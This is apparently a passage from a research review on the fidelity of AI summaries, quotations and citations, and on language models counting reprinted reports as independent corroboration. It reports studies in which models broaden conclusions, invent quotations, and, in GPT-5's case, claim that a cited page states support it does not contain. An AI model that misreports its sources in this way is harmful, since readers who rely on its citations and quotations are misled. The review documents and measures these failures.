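| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
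| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek's count almost doubled. A user who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore get a less faithful summary and trust it more.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so a text can be shortened without broadening its conclusions.

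The study didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been. The present tense is also an ordinary way to summarise research. But someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the original study concluded, and can't tell from "the drug reduces pain" whether its researchers drew such a general conclusion. Readers may not agree on what the sentence means either, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such general statements differently.

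Newer studies find related changes in other texts, though none repeats the experiment. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), models answered questions about the kinds of documents reporters use. They seldom invented facts, but they restated the concerns of someone quoted in an article as their own assertions. Sometimes they kept a vague hedge such as "is seen as" without saying who sees it that way.

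*SciZoom* (2026) counted hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in abstracts of machine-learning papers. The rate fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models removing hedges when they help with writing, but researchers may also have changed their own habits over the same years.

Ordinary fact-checking can miss changes like these. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three families of models rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. They set aside a third of the distortions they detected because the model's assigned point of view justified them. But they also found distortions that pass a claim-by-claim check and leave the text grammatically cleaner than the original. A lost attribution could pass such a check too. If the ward did run out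 of oxygen, a checker who tests "the ward ran out" will approve it, whether or not the summary mentions the nurse.

### Paraphrases inside quotation marks

Readers usually assume that words inside quotation marks are exact. A language model predicts those words the same way it predicts any others. It may reproduce a sentence from the prompt perfectly, but nothing in the process ensures that it does, and a fluent paraphrase inside quotation marks looks the same as an exact copy.

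On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent that then wrote a hostile post about him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days later the site withdrew the article, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

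According to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter responsible was ill and used an experimental tool to extract exact quotations from his source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him work out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh, which he mistook for Shambaugh's actual words. Ars Technica dismissed him. He covered AI for a living and knew that models make things up, which suggests that general awareness of the danger isn't much protection.

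Summaries can lead to the same result. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes how Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, summarised reports with AI tools and then wrote from the summaries. Fifteen of his 53 newsletter posts contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. He said he should have presented them as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted, who wrote the article, replied that she had said nothing he could have been paraphrasing.

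### What a quotation tool can check

Software can keep altered words out of quotations. It can search the source for the exact words between the quotation marks and reject the quotation if they aren't there. Alternatively, the model can mark only where a passage begins and ends, and ordinary software can copy the text. Either method would have stopped the invented quotations at Ars Technica if someone had given the tool Shambaugh's actual words.

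Exact matching does little about the other three errors. "Balanced and fair" appears in the article about the minerals deal, so a search would find the words even if they were misattributed to Zelensky. When an attribution is lost, the remaining text often has no quotation marks, so the tool has nothing to search for. A tool can also help cause this error by copying "supplies were normal" exactly but leaving out "the ministry said" just before it.

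Other tools are meant to link each statement in a summary, including paraphrases, to the sentences it came from. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compares two ways of doing this: using a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and matching sentences with similar meanings. The second worked better, though it also used the larger model. But some of the linked sentences contradicted the summary, in several cases because the two described different moments in a developing crisis. Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to attribution, since "the ward ran out" and "the ministry denied that the ward ran out" are about the same thing.

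A quotation can also match the wording of a secondhand report rather than what the speaker said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had called them "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that word in quotation marks. Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT's version probably came from those reports. A quotation-checking tool that ignores punctuation could find "stupid trade war" in such a report and mark the quotation as accurate.

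If the nurse told the reporter "We nearly ran out on Tuesday" and the newspaper dropped "nearly", a summary could copy the newspaper's quotation exactly and still misquote her. The tool should therefore show which document it searched, and the writer should say "as the newspaper quoted her" when that document isn't the speaker's own.

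## Do AI research tools lead the reader back to the original source?

Someone who asks a model to summarise an article can compare the summary with the article. A research agent instead gives her a report that cites pages she has never seen, so she depends on the citations to find out where each claim came from.

A citation can fail her because the page doesn't support the claim, or because the page supports it but only repeats what another source found. Suppose that a drug reduced pain in 60% of the participants in a trial. A research agent's report might cite the result in four ways:

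| | Page supports the claim | Page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Original source** | The trial's own paper, for the 60% | The trial's own paper, for a figure of 80% |
| **Relay** | A news story that accurately reports the 60% | A news story that mentions the trial but gives no figure |

An accurate news story about a pain study can support a claim without being its original source. A reader who only wants the figure may not need the paper, but one who wants to know how the researchers measured pain still has to find it. Similarly, Popular Science describes a study from May 2026 in which 11% of the results from Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the pages they cited. A report that cited the magazine for this figure would be accurate, but the original source is the study.

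Neither test shows whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model judge separately whether the cited page supports a claim and whether the claim is correct. The model may not use other pages to justify a bad citation, but it isn't told to check whether the claim originated on the cited page.

### How a research agent attaches a citation

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on language models that write from evidence. Among the methods that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing, 20% rely on documents the user supplies, 18% write first and then look for support, and 4% search while writing.

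A research agent that retrieves first typically works like this:

1. The model turns the user's question into search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the model chooses some to open.
3. Software extracts the text of each page, sometimes only up to a fixed length, and gives the page a label.
4. The model writes the report from these texts and puts a page's label after each sentence that draws on it.
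5. Software turns the labels into links.
6. In some systems, the model then revises the report.

An AI research tool can miss the original source early on. A news story about a trial may rank above the trial's paper in the search results, or the paper may be behind a paywall. If the software cuts the news story short, the model may never see the paragraph that names the trial. Even if it does, nothing in these steps requires it to look for the paper, and the news story already contains a sentence it can cite. The order of the results may also matter. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, DeepHalluBench, which reported that agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

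An AI research tool is probably less likely to find the original source if it writes a sentence before looking for a page that supports it, because an accurate retelling may match the sentence better than the original does.

Some systems divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which several "researcher" agents each write a one-page note with its own numbered references. Another agent writes the report from these notes, a plan and a list of the web addresses that the other agents verified. Reference 3 in one note may be a different page from reference 3 in another, so the writing agent has to avoid mixing up the references as well as the facts. It is also a step further from the web pages than the researchers are, which adds another point where errors can occur.

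Revision can remove all of a report's citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from one system, Sonar, had no citations left after the system reflected on its draft and rewrote it. When it was asked to revise the format instead, 21% had none.

### Working links and unsupported claims

The simplest check is whether a reference matches a real publication. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared references the model gave for orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that 49.34% were fully correct. That is an upper limit on how many were useful, because a correct reference can still point to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

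In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions, and used software to pair each sentence in the resulting reports with its citations. They then followed the links to check whether they worked, whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. A language model judged topic and support, after the researchers had calibrated the support test by reviewing 50–100 of the model's judgements.

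For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The contrast was clearest for GPT-5.4, where 100.0% of the links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the claims had support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%, compared with 54.2% for its successor, Opus 4.6. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

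Onweller and colleagues call the third test "factual accuracy", but it measures agreement with the cited page, so a true claim fails if it cites the wrong page, and a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same mistake. The method may also be too strict, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to support.

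The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

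The study's abstract gives the average fall as about 42%, meaning 42 percentage points. The fall was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the harm from deeper search can vary by model. At every depth, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would therefore notice little difference between a well-supported report and a very poorly supported one.

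Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. If so, many of the unsupported claims may be correct statements with the wrong link. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines a similar problem in papers written by AI research agents, where a number may be real but come from a source other than the one named. The obvious automatic check, searching the named source for the number, accepted 87–95% of the claims that should have failed, presumably because a long document contains many numbers and one often matches by accident. A stricter check scored whether the source was the right one. Its approvals were much more reliable, but it failed to approve many sound claims.

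The best models of December 2026 are newer than any that Onweller and colleagues tested, so these percentages may not describe current tools. But they show that a working link is poor evidence that the linked source supports the claim.

### Showing a small model more of each source

Reading more of each page may improve citations, even if reading more pages makes them worse. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a model of 4 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. For each of 63 tasks, the model received the title and abstract of a recent paper on machine learning or language technology as a research question and had to write a brief with citations. In one condition it worked from papers retrieved by a search, and in the other from the papers cited in the original paper.

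With 400-character excerpts from each retrieved source, a separate model judged that the cited source supported 45% of the cited claims. With 1,500-character excerpts, that rose to 58%. For papers the authors had cited, support rose from 37% to 58%. A second judging model also found that longer excerpts helped.

Chaganti also measured whether the model cited the right papers, and longer excerpts did not improve this. When the model worked from retrieved sources, its briefs cited about 40% of the papers on the authors' own list at every excerpt length, mostly because the search found fewer than half of them. Chaganti multiplies support by the share of the right papers cited to get what the study calls trustworthy coverage. With the longest excerpts, this score averaged 0.22 for retrieved sources and 0.33 for the authors' own.

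This is one of the few studies that assess whether a source supports a claim separately from whether it is the right source to cite, but it counts a source as right if one particular paper cited it. That paper may have cited a review for a finding the review took from elsewhere, as papers often do. The model would then gain a point for citing the review and lose one for citing the original study.

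The result also doesn't show that longer excerpts always help. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, and Chaganti notes that an earlier study, WebCiteS, got worse citations from full pages than from selected excerpts. The two experiments are still compatible, because Onweller and colleagues increased the amount of searching, while Chaganti held the search fixed and increased how much of each source the model saw. A tool might do best by reading fewer sources more fully, although neither study tested that combination directly.

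### Can another model catch the errors?

A second model could check each citation before the reader sees it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of models on citations in US court opinions and legal briefs. Lawyers usually cite a case together with the page that supports their point. Verma took real citations, changed some of them, and asked each model whether the cited text supported the passage. If the citation named a page, the model received the text of that page. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the configurations:

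| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a case from an unrelated document | 94.8–99.8 | 93.0–100 |
| Caught another case cited in the same opinion | 73.6–93.0 | – |
| Caught a wrong page of the right case | 36.5–60.6 | 51.5–82.7 |
| Wrongly rejected a sound citation | 4.1–43.7 | 5.4–52.0 |

The models easily detected a change of subject but had difficulty detecting that a page on the right subject lacked the specific point. Some of the changed citations may have supported the passage by chance, since three legal analysts agreed with the expected answers only 84–88% of the time. That would make the models look somewhat worse than they were, but it can't explain most of the gap.

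GPT-5's explanations were worse than its wrong answers because they often described support that the page didn't contain. One passage quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the page number to that of a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated or directly supported the point. Among the misses where the passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A simple search for the exact words would have caught most of them.

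Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and for support on the specific page. For court opinions, this increased the share of wrong pages they caught by 10–28 percentage points, but they also rejected more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 77.9% of wrong pages, up from 59.2%, while its false alarm rate tripled from 11.9% to 36.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved its catch rate by 15 points and its false alarm rate rose by only one point, but it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

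The main test leaves out swaps between a case and the cases that cite it, the confusion that matters most when tracing a rule to its origin. If one court states a rule and a second court quotes it, a lawyer might cite the second as if it had made the rule. A checker that looks only for support would not flag the citation, because the second opinion does support the lawyer's sentence.

In a small test in an appendix, Verma replaced a correctly cited case with another that the cited case discussed only to criticise or to explain why it didn't apply. With 33–37 examples of each kind, the models caught 68–100% of the swaps. Even the lowest of these rates is above the best rate for wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma suggests that such swaps may be harder to detect than wrong pages. These examples are the easier kind of related case, because the two courts disagree or are dealing with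 different situations. The appendix includes no swaps between a case and a later one that repeats its rule with approval.

Lawyers can show that one case draws on another by citing the later case and adding "quoting" or "citing" and the name of the earlier one. A research agent could cite a news story and the study behind it in the same way.

*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could tell accurate citations from inaccurate ones. Life sciences students labeled 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited papers, and the researchers gave GPT-4 the most relevant sentences from the cited paper. Its F1 score was 80 out of 100 for accurate citations but only 9 for inaccurate ones, because it judged nearly every citation accurate.

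Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu's follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro either the full cited paper or the five most relevant sentences from it, selected by software. The model caught 55 of 220 errors with the full paper and 113 with the five sentences. Overall accuracy was 69% both times, so along with the 58 extra errors it caught using the sentences, it must have wrongly rejected roughly 58 more sound citations. Both models are old, and the human labels are not very reliable, since the students' agreement on accuracy was only fair.

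The 2024 dataset does record origin, using the label "indirect" for secondary quotations, where the supporting passage itself cites another article. The students gave this label to 82 citations, or 2.7%. This is probably an undercount, because each citation got only one label and more serious errors took priority. When Sarol and colleagues tested the models, they merged "indirect" with "accurate", reasoning that such citations often report the article's content correctly. That was sensible for a test of support, but it meant that a model was scored as correct when it approved a secondhand source.

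### Reliable sites and popular ones

A tool that can't identify the original source might still favor careful secondhand reports over careless ones, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that models are poor at this. They compared 13 models' numerical answers before and after showing them a claim from one of 132 news sites, which varied separately in popularity and in existing reliability ratings.

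If a model weighed sources well, its answer would change more after a claim from a more reliable site. When the researchers compared pairs of sites on the same question, this happened 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger and newer models did no better, including GPT-5 from 2025, the newest tested. Asking the models to rate a site's reliability before answering helped somewhat.

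The study's abstract also reports that models rely on popularity about twice as much as on reliability. The size of the change in the answer had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The ratio is right, but both effects are tiny, so it would be more accurate to say that which site made the claim had little effect on the models' answers.

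The researchers chose the sites, so the experiment doesn't show which ones a research agent would cite. AI search tools seem to cite less popular sites than ordinary search returns. In a study described in TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes*, more than half of the sources that Google's AI Overviews cited were missing from the top 10 ordinary results for the same query, and 40% were missing from the top 100. These figures are little evidence of whether the cited sources were original, because an obscure website could be a research group's own page or a copy of someone else's article.

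Tools also differ in the quality of the sites they cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation and scored the credibility of the sources separately from how well they supported the answer. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited more non-credible sources on sensitive topics. However, a credible source is not necessarily the original one, since a respected newspaper may be repeating another report. A politician's own website is the original source for what he promised, even if he is unreliable.

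### How often do they cite the original?

Few studies have measured this directly. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) counted the primary sources cited in AI answers about political parties. Primary sources tended to make up a smaller share of the citations in answers about ruling parties, perhaps because other people write so much about those parties that the parties' own pages make up less of the search results. The study notes that primary sources aren't always the best choice, for example when the public has reason to doubt what a party says about itself. It also says the field still needs methods for identifying primary sources among the pages cited.

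*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports a more encouraging result from a small test in which the research modes of three AI products were run three times each. ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research articles, with no reviews. But research articles also repeat other people's findings, especially in their introductions, which is why Sarol and colleagues extended their "indirect" label beyond reviews. A tool that cites only research articles could therefore still fail to lead the reader to the original source for many claims.

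A proper test would start with claims from finished reports on a range of subjects. For each claim, a person would follow the sources back to whoever first made the observation or statement, and record whether the tool had cited that source and whether the cited page supported the claim. If the tool had cited a relay, the tester would also record whether the report said so and whether the page linked to the original. The main result would be:

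origin rate = claims cited to their original source ÷ claims whose original source the tool could have opened

The origin rate's denominator excludes originals that are offline or behind a paywall, since a tool can't fairly lose points for those. A review would count as the original source for its own conclusions. Human researchers should answer the same questions, because without their score nobody could tell whether an origin rate of 60% was worse or better than usual practice.

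Tracing the claims would take a lot of work, but software could help with news. *Infini-News* (2026) provides a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, which a tester could use to find the first appearance of a quotation or statistic. Copying is common enough to make this worthwhile. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), 18.9% of the news articles examined had a near-copy at another outlet. In a separate test, the software that found these copies linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the thoroughly rewritten articles, which a person would still have to trace.

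The earliest article isn't always the original either. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which studies how AI companies might pay publishers, points out that a rule based on publication times rewards whoever published first, who may not have done the reporting. Many of the publication times in its data were also estimates. If a rival heard about the nurse's interview and published its own version before the newspaper did, software that sorted the articles by time would credit the rival.

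## Do models treat repetition as confirmation?

A research agent that looks up the oxygen story may find the newspaper's article, the rival's version and eight reprints, all saying that the ward ran out. If all ten go back to one interview with one nurse, they provide little more evidence than the interview alone, even though their agreement looks like strong support.

### Three reports and three copies

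Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and that any one report is right 65% of the time. A report supporting the claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. If three reports support the claim and their errors are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios to get odds of about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

Now suppose the second and third reports are copies of the first, which would have followed it whether or not it was true. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 65%.

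| Agreeing reports | If independent | If all but one are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% |
| 5 | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% |

A reader who mistakes ten copies for ten independent reports will be almost certain of claims that are false 35% of the time. Many real reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that three agreeing reports from one source can provide as much evidence as anywhere from one to three independent reports.

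Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. For example, two newspapers might both rely on the nurse's interview for the shortage but each send a reporter to ask the supplier about the late delivery. They would then corroborate each other about the delivery but not about the shortage.

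### The illusion of consensus

People often miss this difference too. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people in the United States read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

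Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the group that read two articles, the average rating was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The participants had noticed the experts, since they could pick the right names from a list far better than chance.

In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable. Among them, four experts raised agreement by 20 points and one repeated expert by 14. Yousif and colleagues treat this as no difference because the gap was not statistically significant. But the two groups had only 79 people in total, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

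The illusion nearly vanished when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Four student witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, while one witness cited in four articles raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that repeating an eyewitness's story doesn't add witnesses. With an economic forecast, readers may instead assume that journalists chose the expert for being good, or that four economists all used the same data.

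Later experiments have also found more sensitivity to shared sources. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After the first few posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited one expert or several. With more posts, their confidence kept rising if the posts cited different experts but levelled off if they all cited the same one.

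Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, tested 75 people on 60 claims each and found that only about a third were influenced by whether the sources were independent. A quarter of those people found a shared source more convincing than independent ones. So a model that counts copies as confirmation is making a common human mistake, though not everyone makes it on every subject.

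### When repetition outweighs the source

Language models respond to who makes a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version to accept. The researchers measured how its preference changed when they attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall.

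Repetition could reverse that ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways:

| Social media version | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media version. In the last, they still preferred the government version. Adding a second user, who might be a second witness, had little effect unless the table also appeared again. Printing one user's table twice adds no evidence, but it had almost the full effect.

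The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition, and also told it to consider credibility. When the choice was between a government agency and a table with no source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. This is the study's best result, and it comes from a single small model. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

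Liu and colleagues found a similar effect without repeating any evidence. They gave four small open models 160 words of evidence from one source, either as one record or split across four records. Splitting the evidence increased the probability of the answer it supported by 10–33 percentage points. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record reduced the probability by 9–32 points. A search tool that splits a page into several items can therefore change how much weight a model gives the page.

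### Paraphrases of one document

A search engine often returns the same argument in different words, which is harder to spot than an exact copy. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 passages from the web. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answer, using either different documents or GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single document.

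All four models changed their answers more often with the paraphrases than with different documents. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 69.8% of cases with the paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents, and the gap in the other models ranged from 6 to 12 points. With only one or two passages, however, different documents changed Llama's answer more often, and the paraphrases did so only as more passages were added.

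This doesn't quite show that models prefer repetition to independent evidence. Naphade's different documents came from the same web searches, and nobody traced the sources of their claims, so some may share an origin. GPT-4o's text may also be clearer than the average web page's. There is firmer evidence that extra paraphrases kept changing answers, although by the arithmetic above, those after the first should add nothing.

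The effect was smaller when the prompt already contained one document on each side. All the models' answers shifted less, and Llama again responded more to different documents than to paraphrases. In some of these tests, the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also reports that successive messages in favour of an answer have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. This could be because the models are somewhat sensitive to shared origins, or just because a model already close to certain can't become much more certain.

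### Three reprints of an invented claim

*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a November 2026 study, found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles. It also tested how such copies affect a model's judgement. The 18.9% is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, so many articles' matches were missing. The researchers labelled 150 of the matching pairs with an AI assistant's help. In 52 pairs, both outlets had used the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 pairs were syndicated articles, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

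The researchers invented people and wrote 80 false claims about them, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They showed each claim to four models in one or more reports from invented outlets and asked whether it was true. The important result is how much acceptance rose when the researchers added reprints. Accepting a false claim was not in itself a mistake, because the models had no other information about these people and accepted true claims at nearly the same rates.

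| False claims accepted (%) | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three reprints | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten reprints | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three reprints from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reprints, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

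With two extra reprints, Llama 3.2 went from rejecting nearly all the claims to accepting most of them, and phi4 went from accepting about a fifth to accepting nine tenths. Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate such a change, since a model whose confidence rose from 45% to 55% on every claim would go from accepting none to accepting all. But copies should not raise confidence at all. The effect also remained when the models could answer "unsure", with phi4 accepting 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three reprints.

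Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, since it did not accept a claim after three reprints from the same outlet. Phi4 also responded to repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so reprints could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims more often after three reprints than after one report, but the difference was not statistically significant. It accepted them every time when the reports were worded differently, so a reworded press release would work as well as independent reporting.

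When the researchers attributed three identical texts to Reuters, AP and the BBC, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer of them than when the outlets were invented. The researchers suggest that identical text from rival agencies may look suspicious.

### Telling the model that the reports are copies

The note in the last row of the table told the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, which a news agency sends to many outlets. Acceptance hardly changed for the two small models but fell to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

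Zero is too low, however, because three reprints should count as one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 64% of the claims after a single report. It also rejected every true claim about the invented people when the note was present. The researchers conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. The opposite note, which falsely called the copies independent, did not significantly raise any model's acceptance.

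A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, had almost the same effect as the note on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then accepted 1% of the claims. The table worked better than the note for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 49%, and Llama 3.2, which accepted 42%, while phi4 still accepted 88%. Shao and colleagues instructed newer models to count each source once, which improved some models' estimates and worsened others'.

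*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested four models in the autumn of 2026, when all of them were already old. Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and phi4 (14 billion) date from 2024 and ran in compressed versions, and the two Gemini models date from 2025. The contrast between phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that more capable models make better use of information about shared origins, but four models are too few to establish a trend. The results also don't show how the best models of December 2026 would respond.

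### Showing one report per chain

If a model doesn't discount copied reports, software can remove the copies before the model reads them. When reports appeared to copy one another, the researchers grouped them into chains and showed the model only the earliest report from each.

The simplest way to find copies is to match text. The researchers' program breaks each article into overlapping sequences of five words and links two articles if they share at least about 60% of these. An editor who cuts the last paragraphs of a wire story leaves most of the sequences intact, so the program still finds the copy. A language model that rewrites the story keeps the facts but changes nearly all of the sequences, so the program missed every rewritten article from all three models.

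A second test lists the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article and links the two articles if fewer than 40% of these are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 also had to invent details to make the story look like original reporting. It wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the pairs in which journalists had rewritten the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It also doesn't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

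The researchers then ran both tests on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted true or false claims. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted when it saw all the reports and when it saw one per chain.

| Claims accepted (%) | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
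| False, reprinted | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, reworded by a model | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two outlets acting together | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The filter kept out most of the copied falsehoods. The result for reprints is partly circular, since the same text-matching program had found those chains, but this problem doesn't affect the reworded claims. The filter also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance of true claims had also depended on repetition. In an earlier simulation with all four models, where the text-matching program caught 92% of reprints, the filter reduced acceptance of reprinted falsehoods by 10–24 points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average.

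The filter can't catch a lie that two outlets agree on and write up separately, because neither report copies the other. It also doesn't correct a model's poor judgment. For example, phi4 accepted only about half of the true claims even when it was shown every report.

A simple rule, such as accepting any claim that appears in two separate chains, works badly as a replacement for the model. If a program catches each copy 92% of the time, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies, and the missed copy then counts as the second source. Someone spreading a lie could beat the rule by sending out more copies. The rule would also reject every true story that only one outlet had reported.

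Liu and colleagues prove that if the same set of texts could have come from one source or from several, no program can tell which from the words alone. Journalists look at other evidence, such as agency credits, who owns the outlets, and when each story appeared.

### Can a reprint be evidence?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a copy would appear whether or not the claim was true, but editors may choose not to reprint stories they doubt. Alister and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where a source that several people have read and chosen to share may be more reliable than one that nobody shared. Yousif and colleagues also accept that their participants may have seen the people citing an expert as a kind of filter.

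The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses this example to explain double counting. It adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire report would give him more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two independent reports.

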